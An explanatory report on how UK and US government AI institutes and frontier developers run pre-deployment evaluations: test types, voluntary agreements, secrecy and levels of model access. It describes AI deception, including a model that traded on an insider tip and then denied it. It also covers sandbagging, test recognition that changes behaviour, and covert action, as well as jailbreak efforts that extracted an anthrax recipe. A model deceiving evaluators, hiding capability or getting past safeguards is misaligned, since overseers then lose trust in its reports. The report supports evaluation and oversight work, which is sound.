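# How government institutes and AI developers build and run evaluations of new models together

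## What is an AI evaluation, and which government institutes run them?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well the protections around it hold. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run many of these tests themselves, and governments have also run them since 2023. Two public institutes do most government testing: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a smaller American counterpart inside NIST, the US standards agency. The American body has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anyone can test a model once it is public, but the institutes need the developer to give them access for a pre-deployment test, which is done before release.

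### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Most evaluations test capability, meaning whether a model can do a task at all. In its early work, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, looked at how a series of language models did on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023 (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

A model's propensity is its tendency to do something, as distinct from its ability to do it. To test propensity, evaluators create a situation and observe how the model behaves. For the UK's AI summit in 2023, the research group Apollo Research had a language model manage a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then had a "colleague" give it a tip about a coming merger. The model bought the stock 70% of the time, and when its "manager" asked about the tip, it frequently denied having received one. UK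 AISI described this as a demonstration of a single example that did not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use. Propensity testing has grown since then. In April 2026, UK AISI published an update on its tests of whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research.

Safeguards are measures meant to keep users from accessing a model's harmful capabilities. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and banning accounts. According to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, four UK AISI staff asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe.

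These properties are easy to confuse in a score. A model that refuses every question about anthrax gets zero on an anthrax test because of its safeguards, however much it knows. So evaluators who want to measure capability ask for a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions but has not had the training that makes it refuse harmful ones. Propensity can also distort the measurement. A model might underperform on purpose (sandbagging), or it might recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it otherwise would.

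Even with an honest and compliant model, a low score may only mean that the tester prompted it badly. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. It can mean trying different prompts, changing settings such as how random the output is, giving the model tools, or training it further on similar tasks. In its 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much capability as a well-motivated attacker would. Scores can also come out too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

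### Five kinds of test

UK AISI's published lists include four evaluation techniques: automated question sets, agent tasks, expert red teaming and uplift studies. The institute treats safeguards as a separate subject, so safeguard evaluations are in practice a fifth kind.

Question sets are the least expensive kind of evaluation. The evaluator writes several hundred questions, gives them to the model and marks the answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but open questions show more of what the model knows. UK AISI therefore has a second language model grade open answers against a rubric from domain experts, and calibrates that grader against human scores. A recent American example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, from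 October 2026, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. Scale's head of policy stressed that the questions had to be new to the models, because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely.

Question sets provide limited evidence because answering questions is different from carrying out an attack. UK AISI uses the scores to decide what to investigate more closely and warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

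Agent tasks come closer to real use. The evaluator gives the model a goal and a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, recover from errors and work through many steps. UK AISI often uses capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions in which the agent must find a "flag" somewhere inside a target computer system. A program can check whether the agent found it, so scoring takes little work, and most of the labour goes into building the systems to attack. Such tasks also let evaluators compare models across years. In late 2023 models completed 9% of the cyber tasks that UK AISI rates as apprentice level, and by the time of its December 2025 report they completed 50%.

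The largest tasks of this kind need a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model attempts a multi-stage attack. In spring 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic and OpenAI models one such task, which has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

It also matters where in a task an agent fails. In 2023 METR, a research group that tests AI agents, told one to steal the login details of a volunteer student. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched the student and drafted the email, but got stuck setting up an email account and a fake university website. A pass-or-fail score would record only the failure. UK AISI therefore recommends partial credit for milestones, to give some warning of how close a model is to succeeding.

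In red teaming, experts try to make the model fail or misbehave. UK AISI's red teamers sometimes follow a script of steps, such as the stages of a particular crime, and sometimes start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Experts notice things that no rubric anticipates. But red teaming takes a lot of human time, so it covers fewer areas. The team also usually tries each scenario only once, so it can't tell how much the result would vary on another attempt.

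An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people do a task. Some participants use the model, others use existing tools such as web search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Of all the tests, this comes closest to showing what a government wants to know, which is whether the model would make a dangerous person more dangerous. It is also slow and needs careful design. The organisers have to decide how expert the participants should be, how long they get, whether to give them an incentive to try, and how to check that they were paying attention. They also can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they have to use a harmless substitute task, and the less it resembles the real one, the less the result shows about the real risk.

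In one of its first projects, UK AISI worked with the security firm Trail of Bits and concluded in 2023 that language models might help a novice with a limited number of hacking tasks. The finding rested on experts' judgement, not on a comparison with people working without a model. In separate work, the institute found that models and web search mostly gave users the same information. Models were sometimes better at coaching and troubleshooting, but they were also frequently wrong, so a novice might have ended up worse off for using one.

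Safeguard tests are a type of red teaming that measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past a model's protections. In 2023, UK AISI, working with the company Faculty AI, got past one model's protections immediately with basic prompts, while more elaborate methods took a couple of hours. In 2026, its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. These times do not show a trend, because the models, requests and attackers all differed. When testers fail to get past a model's protections, there may still be a way through that they did not find in the time they had.

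Time is the main constraint on all of this, particularly before a release. In 2024 UK AISI was piloting three tiers of testing to deal with it:

| Tier | What it involves | Time | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; one to two weeks with checking and reporting | A first flag, with low confidence |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | Meaningful conclusions about a suspected jump in capability |
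| Elevated | Full red teaming, possibly an uplift study | Several weeks | Deep assessment of a serious concern |

A worrying result at one tier triggers the next. The weakness is that the least resource-intensive test, which also has the least elicitation behind it, determines whether anyone runs the better ones. The institute listed false negatives at the lower tiers as an open problem. To save days, it also writes, reviews and approves its experiments, and even draft reports, before the model arrives. In 2024 it was also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar "proxy" model, which could be a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. A newer idea is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with access like an employee's.

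### How the institutes came about

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even them". His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that summer and hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks.

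The summit also produced a side agreement of more practical use, in which nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release (Hogarth 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). The UK government then put its taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, on a longer-term footing as the AI Safety Institute. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. By February 2024 the institute had recruited 23 technical researchers and started testing models before release.

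The Biden administration created a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, which signed a memorandum on joint testing with the UK's institute. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar institutes, according to the New York Times.

Both original institutes later dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). A year earlier the institute had also been testing for social bias. In one experiment a model recommended a career in diplomacy to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the time, and to an otherwise identical teenager with poorer parents 13% of the time. The institute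 still studies AI's effects on society, but with more emphasis on manipulation, including a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in *Science* in 2025.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute took its present name after a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes. The systems under test are the same.

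CAISSI's remit differs from the British institute's in that it arguably covers trade as well as safety. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* makes CAISSI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. CAISSI is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also has to assess the systems of rival countries (in 2026 it evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai) and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. UK AISI, by contrast, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

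### Size and powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and, by its own account, £66 million a year in funding. In October, HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Some of its researchers took large pay cuts to join, since most posts pay no more than £145,000. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that it would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but in October the institute's website still listed it under the science department.

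CAISI is much smaller. Its appropriation for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Published comparisons with Britain differ, mostly because they treat a loan differently. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of about $15 million for the year. It estimates that UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, which would put CAISI's headcount at around thirty. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, counts only the $10 million, about one eighth of the British budget. It also found that the center had no permanent director and no longer published its research. A bill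 before Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

Neither institute can approve or ban a model. No US law requires developers or the rest of the government to act on CAISI's findings. When the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, CAISI was only peripherally involved, Transformer reported, although it seems to have tested one of the models days before that model went offline. UK AISI has said since its founding that it is not a regulator and does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

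The AI Safety Institute does not certify models, partly because in 2024 it judged the science of evaluation "too nascent" for independent tests to give the confident assurance that a crash test or drug trial is meant to support. It said it gives developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". The developer decides whether to release the model.

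## What do institutes and developers agree to do together?

Neither institute can make a company hand over an unreleased model, so every pre-deployment test depends on an agreement the developer signed voluntarily. Most of these agreements are memoranda of understanding, which state what the two parties intend to do but are not legally binding. They generally cover access to models before and after release, along with some joint research. Little else about the terms is public, because governments often publish only a one-page summary.

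### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first two memoranda on 29 August 2024, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says each memorandum gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The parties would also do research together on how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes both memoranda as not legally binding.

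The American institute planned to work with the British one on the safety improvements it would suggest to the two companies. The memorandum between the two institutes provided for joint testing and for sharing research, model access and staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 under the memorandum in late 2024.

The Trump administration kept these arrangements and renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, as the American institute was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the earlier partnerships now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward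 safety* said the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

Like the 2024 deals, the 2026 ones broadly cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Their stated purpose has shifted from "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to national security and giving the government a clear view of domestic developers' capabilities and of international competition. NIST also disclosed more about how the work is done. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that their developers had not yet released.

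NIST did not name those models or give the results. Its announcements also leave out the terms that would matter most in a dispute, such as how long the institute gets with a model before release, what the developer has to do if a test goes badly, and who decides what to publish. The agreements may settle these points privately or not at all. NIST said the new agreements were drafted to be flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI, which suggests that some of these points will be decided case by case.

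Companies that signed agreements in May 2026 probably did so partly for political reasons. Axios pointed out that the deals came a day after reports that the White House was considering executive action on AI, including "pre-clearance" of new models, meaning government approval before release. A voluntary testing agreement looks attractive compared with that, whatever a company thinks of the tests.

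The US government has continued to prefer voluntary schemes. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four commitments: internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, independent assessment by an external party, and a board committee that receives the reports. The external party could be a private firm, so the Accord is no substitute for an agreement with CAISSI. Nor is the "Paris call" of November 2026, in which ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, committed to permitting some independent testing. Six governments joined them, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according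 to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### The British arrangements

UK AISI also tests models under voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind has taken part since the institute opened in November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). In December 2025, the British government and Google DeepMind set out a wider relationship in two memoranda.

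The government has published one of these agreements in full, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). It is between Google and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department. A single paragraph near the end covers testing. Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange technical information with it, including on signs that AI progress is speeding up, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum runs for 36 months, is voluntary, and commits neither side to spend anything.

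It is unclear what the institute will get, even from the full text. The memorandum does not define "priority technical access", or state how early access begins, which versions of a model it includes, or whether the institute may publish its findings. The rest of the document covers other matters, including a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Google's Gemini model built around England's school curriculum. So the department whose institute tests Google's models is also exploring whether the government should use them. The memorandum includes a clause, evidently meant to address this difficulty, saying it will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in any competitive process.

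The other memorandum, between Google DeepMind and UK AISI itself, concerns research. In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, UK AISI promised shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and dedicated work between the two teams. The initial topics were the effect of AI on economic activity and the monitoring of a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out while working towards an answer. Isaac and Larter's announcement for Google DeepMind added research on cases where a model follows its instructions correctly but still harms the user's wellbeing. It also mentioned access to proprietary models.

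This closeness puts an institute's objectivity at risk. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, asked whether the institute could stay objective about the models of a company that was now its research partner. William Isaac, Google DeepMind's director of responsibility, replied that the research agreement created "a separate kind of relationship", that it dealt with future questions rather than present models, that no money changed hands, and that the researchers would publish their results. Kahn observed that Isaac had not directly addressed the point about objectivity. The absence of payment helps, but an institute can still come to depend on a company for access and good research problems, and publishing the joint papers would not reveal whether that dependence had softened a test report.

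Microsoft signed agreements with the British and American governments at the same time in May 2026. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. It contains no explicit promise of access to unreleased models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* refers to "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models", but in a passage introducing both agreements. Microsoft was more specific about the American agreement. It and NIST would develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing, in which testers look for misuse and unexpected behaviour.

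These arrangements can lapse without anyone breaking a contract. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of British testing before release. The US government had reportedly asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute, but reversed the request in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

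### One exercise from start to finish

Most of the work in a pre-deployment test happens before the model arrives. The AI Security Institute described its procedure in 2024. Staff start with a risk model, an account of how a particular capability could lead to real harm, such as how skill at certain kinds of coding could help someone attack critical infrastructure. They then write tests for that capability in Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework. They run the tests on models that are already public and, where it makes sense, on experts or novices, depending on whom the risk model is about. Without these baselines, a new model's score would be hard to interpret.

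Next the institute preregisters the exercise. In medicine, researchers preregister a trial by recording their hypothesis and their analysis plan before they see any data, so that they can't adjust the plan to suit the results. The institute's version has four parts:

- the background, including the risk model and the relevant literature
- the method: tasks, baselines, scoring, analysis and presentation
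- the protocol for elicitation
- the form of the results, down to the headline statements the staff expect to make

Research directors and outside advisers review the plan. Preparing it before the model arrives saves days later, lets everyone know what the report will look like, and gives reviewers time to raise objections. This preregistration doesn't protect outsiders the way a public register of drug trials does, because they can't compare the plan with the report unless the institute releases both.

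The preregistered plan has to leave out the final prompts, tool set-up and settings, because nobody knows which prompts will work on a model they haven't tried. It gives only guidelines for finding them. Since elicitation can change a score a good deal, two teams following the same plan could still get different results.

The institute gives code names to each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise, and uses them in its technical set-up and messages so that people outside the testing team don't learn about upcoming models. It divides its staff into groups with named lists of members, who see only the information they need. It also asks the developer for regular technical conversations, before and during the tests, with the people who know the model best. They can describe what the model is good at, which elicitation techniques have worked and which safeguards the company plans to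 use. They can also share internal test results, which the institute uses to calibrate its own. If the developer shares none of this, the institute is more likely to underrate the model.

Testing then moves up through the light, standard and elevated tiers, as far as the findings require. The institute goes from light to standard if the automated tests indicate a relevant increase in capability over the previous best models in an area of concern. A significant increase, or a worrying finding at the standard tier, triggers the elevated tier. Going through all three in sequence would take a month or more. The institute called this scheme its "ideal end state", so some models may not have been tested this way.

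The trigger for the standard tier depends on a comparison with earlier models, so a new model that is as dangerous as its predecessor would not set it off. That is reasonable if the institute examined the predecessor thoroughly, but less so if it didn't. In 2024 the institute was also working on fixed capability thresholds, and aimed to define in advance which test results would count as crossing one.

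The institute reports its findings to the developer before release, while there is still time to act on them. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell a company about findings that might involve national security, a problem that a private testing firm would not have.

The fix depends on what the testers find. If a model has too much knowledge of pathogens, the developer may strengthen its safeguards or release it more narrowly. Flaws in the safeguards can be repaired in quick rounds, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such collaboration. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met roughly once a week until after the release of GPT-5 in August, and the institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In separate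 work in July, CAISI reported security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and the company fixed them within one business day.

The last step, when it happens, is publishing the results. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the two institutes published a general overview that summarized the findings in each area and a longer technical report on o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. More often, the public has had to rely on shorter summaries or the developer's own account.

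This picture of a single exercise with a beginning and an end fits the work of 2024 better than what came later. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the cooperation began with consultations and grew into testing at several stages of a model's development, with daily contact in critical phases. OpenAI argued that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". That is surely right for finding flaws in safeguards, because testers who know a system well find subtler problems. Ongoing collaboration also suits a company best, because months of free expert testing improve its product, whereas a single test with a published result mainly helps other people judge how risky the product is.

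### What each side brings and what it wants

Only the developer can supply the model. The developer also knows from its own testing how to get the best out of the model, and has engineers who can build special configurations for the testers. In return, companies say they want expertise they can't hire. Anthropic named cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, the study of who might attack and how. Microsoft described the relevant security expertise as "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. A biologist at an AI company can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct, but would find it much harder to know which missing piece of knowledge is holding back an actual weapons programme. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of what that piece is.

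The American institute gets this knowledge from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts who advise on testing for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed members from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The group was still growing in May 2026.

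Companies are open about their other reasons to cooperate. OpenAI included "increasing adoption of AI" among the benefits, since customers may trust a product more if a government has tried to break it. OpenAI also wants federal testing as part of a political settlement. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it called for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, for a stronger CAISI, and for a single national safety regime. A developer facing different laws in different states would find one federal tester simpler to deal with.

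The institutes want information for their governments and safer products. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives both purposes. They usually go together but can conflict. An institute should report bad news to ministers as plainly as it can, but if it also helps a company fix its product, it needs the company's goodwill and will be tempted to report the fix instead of the problem. In 2024, UK AISI had listed both roles, as an independent check on company claims and a "constructive partner" to the same companies, without discussing how they might conflict.

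An institute can offer independence that a company can't produce for itself, because the institute chooses which risks to test for and has no stake in the result. Both companies and political staff can threaten that independence. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that officials at CAISSI, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If political staff can influence what the institute tests or says, its findings become less valuable to the public and to developers, who would have little reason to treat a bad result as a technical judgement.

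### Why both sides keep secrets

When an institute tests a model that runs on the developer's computers, every question passes through the developer's systems. The developer could save those questions and, deliberately or accidentally, include them in the training data of its next model, which might then score well because it had seen the test. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer that knew the questions could also train the model to fail them while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. The AI Security Institute therefore argued that developers should promise not to record testers' prompts, known as a non-logging guarantee, and that the institute should keep its full method private.

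The institute also has a security reason to keep its questions and risk models out of a company's logs. A good set of questions about making a weapon amounts to a list of the steps that government experts consider difficult, and the risk models can contain highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might follow them.

A developer can't fully check a result if the institute won't show its questions. If an institute reports that a model gives worrying help with a chemical weapon, the company has to take the finding partly on trust, and may suspect that the questions were poor or the grader was too generous. In 2024 the institute admitted that it still had to work out with companies how much to share to make its results credible without giving away the method. Safeguard testing is easier in this respect because the testers want to hand over what they found.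 OpenAI used attacks that UK AISI had discovered to measure and improve its own monitoring.

Developers also have confidential information to protect. An unreleased model is commercially valuable, and so is news of its release date, which is one reason for the code names. For safeguard tests, Anthropic gave government testers the architecture of its defences, a record of known vulnerabilities and detailed lists of what its policies prohibit. This information would be extremely useful to an attacker. The institute therefore regularly has its systems tested against break-ins, and handles what companies give it under government rules for commercially sensitive information.

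### Outside partners

The American institute also makes research agreements with organisations that don't develop frontier models. Before its 2025 renaming, it agreed to design evaluations with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. DualChem is a later product of that partnership. Under the original plan, Scale would run the tests, and developers of any size could take them once and choose whether to share the results with the institutes. That would save the government from building its own testing capacity for every model, but officials would see only the results that developers were willing to share. NIST also lists a cooperative research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data that its owner does not want to reveal. Such tools could in principle let an institute run secret questions on a secret model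 without either side seeing the other's material. A further memorandum, with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, brings evaluation into procurement, where the government can decline to buy.

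## What does early access let outside evaluators test?

Agreements between institutes and developers provide for "access" to unreleased models but mostly don't specify what that includes. It could mean a login to an ordinary chat service or permission to measure activity inside the model while it runs. Evaluators usually distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. White-box access adds the rest, including the weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model.

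Papers apply these labels differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) counts access to a helpful-only model as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) puts it in a separate category called "outside-the-box". It is more useful to ask what each form of access lets an evaluator find out.

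| Form of access | Question it makes answerable | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface to a checkpoint | What does this version do when a user asks? | Whether a failure comes from inability, refusal or poor prompting |
| Helpful-only model | What could the model do for someone who got past its refusals? | How hard it is to get past them |
| Filters switched on and off | Which layer of protection stops a request? | Whether an attacker could disguise the request |
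| Visible reasoning | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back? | Anything the model does not write down |
| Fine-tuning | How much more can further training draw out? | Whether the training revealed the skill or taught it |
| Grey-box: probabilities of each word | How close was the model to a different answer? | Why it preferred the one it gave |
| White-box: activations and gradients | Does something inside the model indicate lying, or recognition of a test? | Whether the evaluator has read the internals correctly |
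| The developer's own results and staff | Do outside and inside results agree, and where should testers look? | Whether the developer left something out |

### How each form works

Through the ordinary interface, which a developer's customers use to connect their software to a model, evaluators can query a checkpoint that customers can't see yet. This is enough for question sets, agent tasks and much red teaming. But evaluators learn only how the model responds to the prompts they think to send, and Charnock and colleagues note that such black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues also list problems with the interface itself, such as bugs that appear only after hours of running, very low limits on the number of queries, and providers that switch to a weaker version without notice when their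 servers are busy, which can lead evaluators to report a score for the wrong model.

A helpful-only model doesn't refuse requests, so evaluators can rule out refusal as the reason it fails a task. They also want such a model for propensity tests, because safety training may suppress a tendency to deceive or seek power without removing it, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out.

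Filters run separately from the model, so evaluators who can switch them off can send the same request with and without them to see whether the model itself refuses or only the filter blocks the request. Seeing how the filter classified each message also helps. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes this kind of detail, along with several versions of their filters.

An evaluator who can read a model's raw chain of thought, its written reasoning, has a better chance of telling whether the model doesn't know something or is choosing not to say it. An evaluator who can also edit that reasoning can test how it affects the model's behavior. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed passages in which OpenAI's o3 model speculated that it was in a test, and the model's rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from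 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators could not have established from the model's answers alone that its written suspicion of being tested affected its behavior.

Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples the evaluator chooses. It can undo refusals and bring out skills that prompting misses, so it gives a better estimate of the most a determined attacker could get from the model. It also helps evaluators check for sandbagging. If a model does badly on a task and then does well after very little extra training, it probably had the skill already.

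Evaluators can test a model faster if they can see the probabilities it calculates. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each it calculates how likely every candidate is. The ordinary interface may return only the token the model picked. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.3. An evaluator who estimates this by asking the question 100 times will have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, while one who can see the probabilities gets the figure from a single query. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could offer this kind of access to partly make up for a short testing period.

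White-box methods work on the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Evaluators can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns that go with lying or with recognising a test. When Anthropic used probes and a related tool on its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition the model put into words. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to test recognition, a technique called steering, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Another white-box tool, the gradient, measures how a small change inside the model or in its input would alter the output. Evaluators can use it to search for attacks they would be unlikely to find by trial and error.

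Evaluators also need information about the model. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain why the model failed a task it is capable of doing. A list of the dangerous topics in the training data indicates where to look. Evaluators also want the developer's own scores to calibrate theirs, but sometimes they receive only an assurance. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful to know but hard for outsiders to check. A few evaluators have since worked on site, with wider access to staff and internal systems.

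### Why capability and safeguards need separate tests

A hypothetical example shows how results from different versions of a model relate to each other. An institute asks three versions of the same model 200 hazardous questions about pathogens, after fine-tuning the third version on similar questions that are not among the 200.

| Version | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Release version, with its safeguards | 15 | 7.5% |
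| Helpful-only version | 140 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned version | 160 | 80% |

An institute that had only the release version would report 7.5%, and readers might conclude that the model knows little about pathogens, even though it can answer most of the questions. The 62.5-point gap (125 questions) between the release and helpful-only versions measures how much the safeguards withhold from someone who simply asks. The 10-point gap (20 questions) between the helpful-only and fine-tuned versions measures what the institute's prompting failed to draw out, plus anything the fine-tuning taught the model.

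Neither gap measures how strong the safeguards are. One model's safeguards might fail after ten minutes of rephrasing and another's might withstand a month of attacks by experts, yet both models could score 7.5% on plain questions. To tell them apart, the institute has to attack the release version and record how much effort it takes to get the withheld answers. The capability test is still necessary because it determines how much the attack result matters. If the helpful-only version had scored only 9%, getting past the safeguards would gain an attacker almost nothing, and the developer could accept weak ones.

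A fourth run, on the release version with its filters off, would show how many of the 125 answers the model itself withholds and how many only the filters catch. The result would affect how the developer fixes the problem, because adjusting a filter doesn't require retraining the model. Someone should also read the 15 correct answers, which may be textbook facts or the most dangerous answers in the set.

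The 10-point gap is harder to interpret. With only 200 questions, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 18 points if the two runs were independent. The institute also can't easily separate knowledge that fine-tuning revealed from knowledge that it added. How much the gap matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can only type prompts is closer to the 70% case, and only after getting past the safeguards. Someone who has stolen the weights, or who can use a fine-tuning service with weak checks, could reach 80%. If the developer publishes the weights, 80% is the figure to plan for, and the 7.5% figure is of little use because users can train the refusals away.

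In 2024, the AI Security Institute asked for the access all these runs require: a helpful-only model alongside the version due for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning.

### What testing before release adds

Once a model is on sale, its safeguards hide what it can do from outside evaluators, and query limits may leave them too little data for a firm conclusion. Developers could ease both restrictions after launch, for example by handing over a helpful-only model with a higher query limit. Charnock and colleagues read the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest protections, along with the models' reasoning, for monitoring after release. In practice, though, evaluators have usually obtained special versions during negotiations over a launch.

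The clearest advantage of testing early is that the developer has time to fix a problem or postpone the launch. After the launch, the developer has to fix the problem before someone exploits it. If it has published the weights, it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

An early test also provides a baseline. After release, developers add tools, let the model take in longer texts or open it to fine-tuning, and outsiders build better scaffolds. The AI Security Institute named all of these as reasons to test again. By repeating the tasks they ran before release, evaluators can estimate how much a change has improved the model's performance.

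### When the tested model is a stand-in

The earlier evaluators start, the more likely it is that the model they test differs from the one the public gets. The British institute's idea of doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model depends on the proxy being similar enough to the released model. In 2024, the institute considered how to define that similarity and how to validate the results to be open scientific questions.

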